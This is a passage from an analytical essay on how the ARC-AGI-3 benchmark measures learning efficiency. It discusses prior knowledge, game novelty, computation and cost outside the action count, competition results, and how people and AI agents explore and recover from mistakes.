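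Accepting differences in prior knowledge seems right for a claim about performance, such as that a model can handle a new grid game in fewer actions than most people who finish it. It isn't enough for a claim that the model learns more efficiently than people, because a player who knows more at the start can learn less and still finish sooner. ARC Prize makes this stronger claim when it calls its score a measure of learning efficiency. It tries to equalize prior knowledge by basing its tasks on core knowledge, and in practice accepts whatever differences remain. Even a rough measurement of those differences would make the stronger claim much easier to defend.

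### A game is new only once

A person can play a game for the first time only once, so each new baseline, such as one for people with notepads, needs new participants. A model is easier to retest because researchers can restart it without any memory of the last run. But its successors may have trained on what people have since published about the game.

A lot of training material on ARC Prize's games already exists. People and programs have played the games more than a million times, and ARC Prize has released hundreds of human replays. Liu and colleagues wrote a plain-language catalogue of 354 rules in the 25 public games. The catalogue is valuable for research, but it would also serve as instructions for any model trained on it.

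The hidden games stay novel for longer, though not indefinitely. To test a commercial model on the 55 semi-private games, ARC Prize has to send the screens to the company's servers. GPT-6 Astra alone has official results for 12 configurations, so OpenAI's computers have processed these games many times. ARC Prize considers the risk of a leak small. It keeps the other 55 games for the competition and shares them with very few partners.

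Ying and colleagues call novelty "ephemeral" and propose treating a benchmark as a process that keeps producing new games. Designers could combine or alter the rules of existing games, or have language models write new ones, with people checking that the results are playable and make sense. This would take less work than inventing every game by hand. But if the generator became public, developers could train systems on its output until its style was familiar, which would again be domain-specific overfitting. Games written by a language model might also resemble what other language models have already learned. Lenton and colleagues take the simpler precaution of testing outside submissions on 50 new rules that they keep secret.

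Newly released commercial games are another source of new tasks. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The release date rules out training on the finished game, but the model could have learned a lot from discussions of the original Slay the Spire.

A benchmark could also replace some of its hidden games every year and test each new model on both the old and the new ones. First-time human players would need to score about the same on both sets. If a model then did much better on the old games, it had probably been exposed to them or to very similar games.

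## Computation, time and money outside the action count

Even when a game is new to every player, some players do far more work between moves than others, and RHAE does not count this work. Banwait points out that the formula therefore favours agents that analyse and plan at length over agents that learn by trying things.

### Searching thousands of positions to play 15 moves

Schema, a harness that has reached about 99% on the public games, shows how far this can go. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe four operations, which the model can use in any order:

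1. The model writes a program that contains its current theory of the game. Given a screen and a move, the program predicts the next screen.
2. The harness runs every move made so far through the program and lists the wrong predictions, so that the model can correct its theory.
3. The model picks a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a spot where it can test a doubtful rule. A search procedure then tries out sequences of moves inside the program until one reaches the target.
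4. The harness plays that sequence in the real game, one move at a time. If a screen differs from the prediction, the harness drops the rest of the plan and hands the surprise back to the model.

Only the fourth operation uses actions. On the third level of ls20, the program correctly predicted 138 of the 139 moves recorded so far. It had no rule for an object that changes the colour of the symbol the player carries. After the model added this rule, the program predicted all 139 correctly, and a search through 2,496 positions found a plan of 15 moves.

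If the human baseline for such a level is 40 actions and the agent plays only the 15 planned moves, the agent scores the maximum of 115%. If every position in the search also counted as an action, it would score (40/2,511)², or 0.03%.

### Whether the search deserves credit

Planning is one of the abilities the games are supposed to test, and people can also plan without adding to their action count. A visitor to the testing centre could look at the screen for five minutes, imagine several routes and play the best one. Search is also useless without a correct theory of the game, which the agent can get only by playing. Zeng and colleagues add that experiments in the real world cost money, so it is valuable to need few of them.

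Nobody can hold 2,496 positions in their head, and the people in San Francisco had no computer to keep track of them. The human baseline therefore includes detours by people who knew the rules but couldn't work out the shortest route. An agent that avoids those detours by searching has not necessarily learned faster.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much each part of Schema contributes. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human action counts, with up to 2,000 actions per game:

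| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checks against earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No search | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No interruption when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Noticing mistakes added 20 points, compared with about 14 for search. In one game, the version that did not interrupt its plans planned 43 moves that relied on using a refuelling station twice. The first move showed that stations disappear after use, but the agent played the other 42 and ran out of energy. Much of Schema's advantage therefore comes from paying attention to evidence, which a test of learning should reward.

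The results on the fifth level of ls20 support the critics, though. The version without search started the level with a program that passed all 252 checks against earlier moves, so it seems to have understood the game. It still needed 233 actions, because the model had to plan its routes without running a search, while the complete version needed 65. If neither score reached the cap, the complete version would score 13 times as much. This is a single pair of runs, but most of the difference probably reflects computation rather than learning.

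Counting simulated moves as actions would be a poor solution. Searching a few thousand positions takes very little computation, and most of the expense usually comes from the language model that writes the program. Schema can save money overall. Zeng and colleagues estimate that on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.40 per finished level with Schema and $4.00 with a basic harness. Schema cost more on early levels, while the model was building its program, and less on levels 9 to 14, where it could reuse what it had written. Zeng and colleagues give no such figures for ARC-AGI-3, so it isn't clear whether Schema saves money there too.

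### What GPT-6 Astra's runs cost

ARC Prize did publish costs for its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Each figure is the price of one run through the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | $26,098 | $17,332 |

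The Provider Adapter scored much higher and also cost less at every setting. ARC Prize compared the two harnesses on 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both had solved, including some on public games. The Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the game again on every turn.

More surprisingly, the most thorough setting was the cheapest in both harnesses. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that reasons more on each turn may need fewer turns. Suppose each turn costs 10 cents for reading the screen and the history, and careful reasoning adds 5 cents. A run of 100 turns without careful reasoning then costs $10, and a run of 60 turns with it costs $9. The low setting in the Standard harness doesn't fit this pattern. It had the lowest score of all, so perhaps many of its runs got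 stuck and ended early.

### What a person costs

ARC Prize compares these costs with the $115 it paid people for a 90-minute session. People attempted about nine games per session, so they earned about $12.78 per attempted game, not counting the $5 bonus for each game they finished. Astra's cheapest run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $315 per game, roughly 25 times the human figure.

The cost per attempt somewhat understates what people cost compared with Astra, which finished nearly every game, while people finished 42% of their attempts on the public games. At that rate, $12.78 per attempt is about $35 per finished game, including the bonus. If participants played only six games per session, as the total number of attempts suggests, and received $140 instead of $115, the cost per finished game rises to about $60. People were still at least five times cheaper, unless they finish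 a much smaller share of the hidden games than of the public ones.

ARC Prize then suggests that the cost of the brain's energy is a closer equivalent to the cost of an AI system, because most of the fee pays for people's time and willingness to take part. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours over 90 minutes. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, this costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. By this measure, Astra costs nearly half a million times as much as a person.

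The calculation is correct, but the comparison is unfair to the AI system because OpenAI's price has to cover chips, buildings, staff and perhaps some profit, as well as electricity. If electricity made up 5% of the price, a hypothetical share, the ratio would fall to about 24,000. The brain also gets its energy from food, not from the grid. If 2,000 kilocalories of food cost $10, the brain's share for the session would cost about 13 cents, more than 20 times ARC Prize's figure.

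Comparing the energy that brains and computers use would be a good way to measure how efficiently each solves games, but this requires the AI system's electricity use, which ARC Prize doesn't report. An employer choosing between a person and a model should compare the person's wage with the model's price. Comparing the energy cost of one with the full price of the other doesn't help with either question.

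### One graphics card for nine hours

The ARC Prize 2026 competition limited computation directly. Entries had to be open source, and ARC Prize allowed no internet access during the evaluation, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. According to Banwait, each entry had one graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 with 96 gigabytes of memory, and nine hours for all the hidden games. An entry that played 55 games one after another would have just under ten minutes for each, close to the 8.1 minutes that a typical successful human attempt took, but entries could also play several games at once.

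Under these rules, an agent that spends too long thinking about one game runs out of time for the others. Much of the work therefore went into making models smaller and faster. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes fitting an open model with 176 billion parameters onto the card by removing parts of the model and storing much of the rest at three bits per number. A small helper model predicted the next tokens to speed up the large one. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's provisional public leaderboard.

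Scores rose quickly during the year. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with an agent called The Duck, which ran an open model with 27 billion parameters. Banwait lists the agent's score as 1.21%. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs also won in the final results in December, with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed.

The winning score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness. It is below the 81.2% that Faisal gives for Claude Fable 5.2 in the same harness, and below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in the Provider Adapter. These comparisons are rough because the competition used different hidden games and let entrants design their software for the benchmark.

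Comparing the systems on a fixed budget can reverse their order. If renting the card costs $2 an hour, the winning entry's nine hours cost $18. GPT-6 Astra costs $315 per game, so $18 would pay for about 6% of one game. Tufa Labs would win easily on a budget of $18, but Astra would win on $20,000. Neither amount includes the cost of developing and training the systems, which is very high for a frontier model. Frieder's entry also needed training beforehand, including some reinforcement learning on recorded play.

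### Giving people and agents the same time

Time limits can also change whether humans or AI systems score higher. In RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR published in 2024, AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine learning research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, which could be spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could try out ideas much faster, but the experts made better use of extra time. Those agents are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows why a comparison should cover more than one time limit.

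In a newer comparison, Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra with Schema for 36 hours on MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze with 256 rooms and 100 gems. The system collected 33 gems. The top 50 people on the leaderboard collected a median of 29 and had played for an average of 37.2 hours.

The average human playing time is similar to the agent's, but it is a misleading basis for comparison because two people had played for more than 200 hours each. The median among these 50 players is only 15 hours. Ten of them collected more gems than the agent in less than 36 hours, including one who found 79 in under 11 hours.

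The agent used 27,819 actions, while the 50 people used an average of 65,876, and everyone who found more gems than the agent used at least 34,971. The list gives only final totals, so some of those people may already have been ahead of the agent after 27,819 actions. Still, the agent looks strong per action, although it looks mediocre per hour. The 50 people are the top of the leaderboard, so an ordinary player would presumably do worse on both measures.

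### What to publish beside the score

ARC Prize doesn't ignore cost altogether. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task, and the accompanying text describes intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". But people mostly quote the percentage, which contains no information about cost. Four quantities would make it much easier to interpret:

- Actions, for each level and including those on unfinished levels, as the measure of experience.
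- Tokens, with separate totals for reading and writing. These show how much work the model did, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Time spent running code needs its own figure.
- Elapsed time, with the number of games played in parallel. For people, ARC Prize has published this. For Astra, it has said how much faster one harness was than the other, but not how many hours either took.
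- Money, with the date and the prices used. This is the most practical figure for a buyer, but it can change overnight when a company cuts its prices, even though the model is no better at learning.

Each total should include every run that contributed to the result. In July, Zeng and colleagues reported about 99% for a version of Schema that first played every game with Opus 4.8, then replayed any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule, but RHAE counts only the actions in the run they kept. Suppose an agent has an even chance of scoring 100% or 60% on a game. Its average is 80%, but replaying the game once after a 60% and keeping the higher score raises the average to 90%, although the agent is no better at learning. Schema later reached 99.2% with Fable 5 alone, so it did not need the retries to score that high. Banwait reports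 72.5% on the public games when taking the best score per game across several runs, and 59.4% for a single pass.

A graph of score against time or spending can show more than a single total. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) plots the RHAE of its agents against both on the public games. It also compares its score of 85.1% with ARC Prize's 13.3% for the same model, but warns that the comparison is only indicative because the two evaluations had different budgets. With curves for both systems, a reader could see which was ahead at any budget. Zeng and colleagues come close to this on MazeBench, where they compare Schema with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both running on GPT-6 Astra, after the same 20,673 actions and at a similar token cost. Schema had 30 gems and Codex had 23.

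## What action efficiency shows beyond completion

ARC Prize tested almost 500 people to get its human action counts. Calculating a pass rate for AI systems doesn't require these counts, so they are worth collecting only if evaluators can learn something from them that a list of finished levels doesn't show. Evaluators learned a lot from them about search programs but almost nothing about the first frontier models. For today's best models, the counts show more than the official score does, because the score stops rising soon after a system passes the human baseline.

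### Exploration and execution

A player's total action count doesn't show how many actions went to exploration and how many to execution. For example, two players may each take 40 actions on a level, but one uses 10 to experiment and then follows a 30-move route, while the other guesses the rules immediately and plans badly.

ARC Prize estimates how many actions exploration takes by comparing the best first run with the optimal playthrough, by someone who already knows the game. If the optimal playthrough of a level takes 20 actions and the best first run takes 26, the best first-time player needed 6 extra actions to work out the rules.

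This estimate is probably too low for most players. With enough players, somebody will guess the rules correctly and need hardly any experiments, so the gap shrinks as ARC Prize tests more people, even though the game stays the same. The 20 actions between the optimal playthrough and the baseline are closer to the number a typical finisher uses to learn the rules, but they include detours by people who already knew them.

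A more direct method is to identify when the player understood the rules. Liu and colleagues did this using what people said aloud and what models wrote while playing the public games. On average, people recognized a rule 90.8 actions after it first took effect, and models with harnesses recognized one after 24.4. After recognizing all the main rules they needed for a level, people took another 95.1 actions to finish it, and the models took 49.2.

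By these figures, the models were nearly four times as quick as people at recognizing rules and about twice as quick at using them. But people may often understand a rule before they mention it. If so, the figures make people look slower at recognizing rules, and quicker at using them, than they were.

Good exploration can take very few actions. In one run of ls20, Banwait's agent examined the opening screen for six turns before pressing a key. It had guessed that one object was the player and that a bar was a move counter. When it pressed one key, the object moved one tile and the bar got shorter, which confirmed both guesses.

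*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) directly varied how much an agent explored. The agent had separate phases for exploring, checking and planning, and ran on a very small language model. On five public games, it won none without exploration, two with one exploratory action, one with three and two with five. These differences are only one or two games, and the agent scored zero without exploration because its planning step did not act without a hypothesis. A somewhat larger model won one of the five games without exploring.

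Liew also reports that a single blind move is enough to win 10 of the 25 public games. Nobody could properly finish six or more levels in one move, so either these wins cover only part of a game or a software fault ended it early. Liew describes a fault that bypasses 18 games in one step. A pass rate would count such a win as an ordinary success, but an action count of one clearly shows that something went wrong.

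### Scores from the preview to December 2026

The action count was most informative in the 2025 preview competition, where most entries searched for solutions with little understanding of the games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% by training a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels using 255,964 actions, or more than 14,000 per completed level.

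StochasticGoose had both the highest score and the most completed levels, so counting actions did not change who came first. Below first place, ranking by score gave a different order from ranking by levels completed. GuidedRandomAgent completed 11 levels but scored only 2.24%, the lowest of the seven scores that ARC Prize lists. Play Zero Agent, which combined random moves with a language model, completed five levels and scored 4.37%.

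ARC Prize gave second place to Blind Squirrel, which scored 6.71%, although Fluxonian scored 8.04%. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, and Fluxonian may not have qualified for a prize, but the results table lists entries in order of completed levels rather than scores.

The official scores of frontier models on the full benchmark have risen quickly:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
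|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
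| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last two rows come from Faisal's report on the December results. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100%.

At launch, the action count added almost nothing to what a list of finished levels would have shown. A model that matches people on the first level of a six-level game and then gets stuck earns about 0.09% on a benchmark of 55 games. A model would get Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% by doing this in about six games, and Grok's 0.10% by doing it in about one.

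GPT-6 Astra's September results were the first in which a frontier model's action counts mattered much. In the Provider Adapter, at the maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A typical person who completes the levels would use fewer actions than the baseline on about half of them.

ARC Prize points out that a completion score would have shown that Astra solved the games, but not how efficiently it learned to solve them. A brute-force program with enough moves could also have a pass rate close to 100%. Astra's action counts rule out brute force, but they can't distinguish quick learning from prior knowledge.

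### Whether models either fail or play like people

ARC Prize no longer expects frontier models to finish games inefficiently, because these models generally play within the range of human efficiency once they understand a game. If so, the list of levels a model finished contains most of the information in its score.

The action limit could produce part of this pattern. If ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human action count, an agent that would have finished at eight times that count is recorded as a failure, so the data can't include very wasteful successes. But the data could still include successes at two to four times the human count, and Astra used more actions than the baseline on only about 4% of levels.

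Banwait's agent from November 2026, which ran an open model on one graphics card, is a better test. It had about 2,000 actions for each public game, so it could have finished many levels while wasting a lot of actions. It finished 143 of 183 levels (78%). Its median action ratio on those levels was 0.77, or 23% fewer actions than the human baseline, yet it scored only 59.4%.

Banwait divided the missing 40.6 points by where the agent lost them:

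| Source of the loss | Points |
|---|---|
| Levels the agent tried but did not finish | 9.2 |
| Later levels it never reached | 20.1 |
| Extra actions on finished levels | 11.3 |

Unfinished levels account for 72% of the loss. About half the total loss comes from levels the agent never saw, and it might have solved some of those if it could have skipped the level where it got stuck. Banwait attributes the whole 72% to the agent misperceiving the games. This is an interpretation of the agent's records, since the point totals don't show why it got stuck.

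The agent would have scored 70.7% if it had matched the human baseline on every level it finished, so its extra actions lowered its score. It used more actions than the baseline on 34% of the finished levels. If those levels carried about a third of the weight, their average score was roughly 50%, which corresponds to about 1.4 times as many actions as the human baseline.

This is still well within the human range, because about half the people who finish a level use more actions than the baseline. The result therefore supports ARC Prize's revised view, but "binary" is too strong a word.

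In a second run, Banwait gave the agent a computed description of each screen. The median ratio fell to 0.68 and the score rose to 63.5%. Banwait ran each version only once, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### First and repeated runs

Having a player repeat a task gives an estimate of how much of the player's efficiency came from learning, which the first run alone can't show. The player no longer has to find out the rules on the second run, so the drop in actions approximates how many the player used to explore on the first.

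Yin and colleagues did this with people on browser tasks. On the second attempt, people were better at dealing with obstacles that the researchers had added to the websites, such as a false message that a change had been saved. Yin and colleagues report these pass rates:

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified website | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| Website with an obstacle | 66.4% | 75.0% |
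| Difference | 10.0 points | 5.7 points |

A pass rate can therefore also measure learning if the same people take the test twice. The study can't compare this learning with that of AI agents, because the agents kept no memory between runs. Obstacles lowered the pass rates of the six main agents by an average of 22.9 points, but nobody knows how much of that gap a second attempt with memory would have closed.

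In ARC-AGI-3, an agent could play a game, keep its notes and play again. If it needs 60 actions on a level the first time and 20 the second, it learned something useful. If it needs 20 both times, it had little left to learn after the first few moves, which could mean that it learned quickly or had prior knowledge.

The second run should also keep the same rules but move the objects and walls, so that only knowledge of the rules helps. Otherwise, the agent could replay the moves that worked before without understanding anything.

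In ARC Prize's own study, some participants restarted a level after finding the solution, to finish it in fewer moves. The moves after such a restart in the public replays would be a good sample of almost pure execution.

### Learning curves

For the preview, ARC Prize plotted the level each person had reached in a game against the number of actions they had taken so far, a method it adopted from the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. A steep line means the player needed few actions per level, and a flat stretch shows where the player got stuck.

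The area under such a curve summarizes it in one number. The area is larger when a player finishes the same levels earlier. Unlike the human baseline, the area can include people who give up, because a level they never finish adds nothing to it.

But the area can disagree sharply with RHAE. Suppose three players finish a four-level game in 100 actions each, and the human baseline is 25 actions on every level. This table gives the area over the first 200 actions as a share of the maximum:

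| Actions on levels 1 to 4 | Area under the curve | RHAE for the game |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 58% | 100% |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 69% | 100% |
| 10, 10, 10, 70 | 80% | 74% |

The first player has the smallest area because a slow first level delays all the others. Yet this player may be the best learner of the three, having used the first level to work out rules that made the rest easy. RHAE penalizes a slow start less because it gives early levels little weight.

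The action ratio on each level is more useful for measuring learning than either total. The first player's ratio falls from 2.8 to 0.4, while the second player's stays at 1. The human baselines already reflect what people learn as they play, so a constant ratio of 1 means the player learned about as fast as the human finishers. A falling ratio suggests that the player gained more from the earlier levels than people did, though the later levels may just have suited the player better.

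Curves can also show differences that final totals don't. Banwait compared the agent with The Duck, the winner of the first milestone prize, using the same model and type of graphics card. After two hours, Banwait's agent had finished 97 levels and The Duck 63. By the end, the gap had narrowed, with totals of 143 and 129. These curves plot progress against time rather than actions, so they measure speed of progress rather than learning efficiency.

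### Transfer between levels

Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a good learner should be able to reuse what it has learned. This depends partly on memory. OpenAI reports that no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level of the game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when the harness preserved its reasoning.

Researchers can compare play with and without the earlier levels more easily for an AI agent than for people, because they can erase what the agent has learned. Frieder's agents, for example, learn during play only through the text in their context window and their own files, which contain confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

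A researcher could run such an agent on level 4 three times, each starting with an empty conversation, and give it its own files from levels 1 to 3 in the first run, files from an unrelated game in the second, and no files in the third. If it needed 30, 42 and 45 actions respectively, general habits and scripts would have saved 3 actions, and knowledge of this particular game another 12.

Each condition would need several runs, because a single run could easily be off by more than 3 actions. The test would also need levels that an agent can start directly, which ARC Prize's normal rules don't allow.

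### How people and models explore

Think-aloud recordings often show why a player made a move, which an action count can't show. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the purpose of each stretch of play. A researcher checked 30 of these classifications and found no mistakes, though a sample this small could miss an error rate of several percent.

People made 47.2% of their actions purely to reach a goal, 9.1% purely to gather information and 28.4% for both reasons. In models' successful runs, the shares were 57.1%, 11.9% and 30.5%. Both groups therefore did most of their exploring while trying to make progress, so an action count does not divide neatly into exploration and execution.

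Liu and colleagues then looked more closely at the actions that had an information purpose:

| Reason for gathering information | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| A combination of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

One participant playing sc25 suspected that a yellow pattern caused teleportation, drew it and checked where the character ended up. When the character later arrived somewhere unexpected, the participant went back over earlier moves, tried other patterns and suggested that the character's size might matter. In lf52, a participant had no idea what some new purple objects were and simply clicked on them.

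Liu and colleagues conclude that people explore without a hypothesis more often than models do, but the table doesn't quite establish this, because more than a third of the models' information-seeking actions are in the combined category. If most of those actions included some exploration without a hypothesis, the models' total could be as high as 46%.

People also described what they learned less precisely than models did. In half the human runs, the player described a rule only roughly, for example by saying that an enemy follows the player, without mentioning the delay. This happened in 14.3% of the models' runs. Models often recorded exact distances and coordinates, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the lengths of moving parts and the positions of their controls. Exact records make it easier to plan a short route, which may partly explain why models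 needed about half as many actions as people after they understood a level.

### Mistakes and recovery

Liu and colleagues recorded mistakes in 144 human runs and 119 runs by models with harnesses:

| Type of mistake | People: recorded | People: corrected | Models: recorded | Models: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about a rule | 15 | 11 (73%) | 593 | 451 (76%) |
| Plan that failed | 1,002 | 916 (91%) | 822 | 728 (89%) |
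| Wrong key or click | 136 | 134 (99%) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

In cn04, for example, a participant thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, and later found that clicking its white end was enough.

Models appear to have far more false beliefs than people, probably because theirs are easier to find. Models state their theories in notes and code, while people keep many of theirs to themselves. Fifteen false beliefs seems too few for people playing 144 games without instructions.

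These players made 136 slips in about 137,000 actions, so clumsiness hardly affected their counts. This helps to answer the worry that people might waste many actions in the human baseline by pressing the wrong key.

People and models corrected their mistakes at similar rates, though the models made too few slips to compare that category. But the table includes only successful runs, and a player who can't correct an important mistake usually doesn't finish, so the rates must be higher than they would be for all players.

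In Banwait's records, the agent restated its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it finished. In vc33, it declared the game unsolvable after 739 actions and then made another 1,240. Frequent changes of mind are therefore poor evidence of learning unless the new ideas also predict more accurately what happens next.

### Comparing systems above the human baseline

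For systems near the top of the scale, RHAE mostly measures how reliably they finish the hardest levels, because level scores are capped.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at the high reasoning setting and 98.6% at the maximum. On a benchmark of 55 games, failing the last level of one six-level game lowers the score by about half a point, so two or three such failures could explain the whole gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence that one setting is better than the other.

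The score still separates models in the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. If ARC Prize's revised view holds for these models too, most of the difference comes from how many levels they finish.

For systems that finish nearly every level, the median action ratio is more useful than the capped score. But it covers only finished levels, so it can make a better system look worse. Suppose one agent finishes 60 easy levels with a ratio of 0.7 on each. Another does equally well on those 60 and also finishes 80 harder levels with a ratio of 1.2 on each. The second agent is clearly better, but its median is 1.2, compared with 0.7 for the first. Comparing ratios only on levels that both agents finished avoids this problem.

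Below some point, using fewer actions also stops being evidence of better learning. If nothing on the opening screen reveals a rule, a player needs at least one action to discover it. A system that regularly matches the optimal playthrough on its first run must be guessing very well or already know the rules. Publishing Astra's action counts beside those of the optimal playthrough and the best human first run would show how close Astra comes to that point.

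The action count would become more informative again if the games were harder to explore. Liu and colleagues note that players can understand many of the current rules from immediate changes on the screen. They suggest games with hidden states, random outcomes and delayed effects, where a player must gather evidence over many actions to work out a rule.
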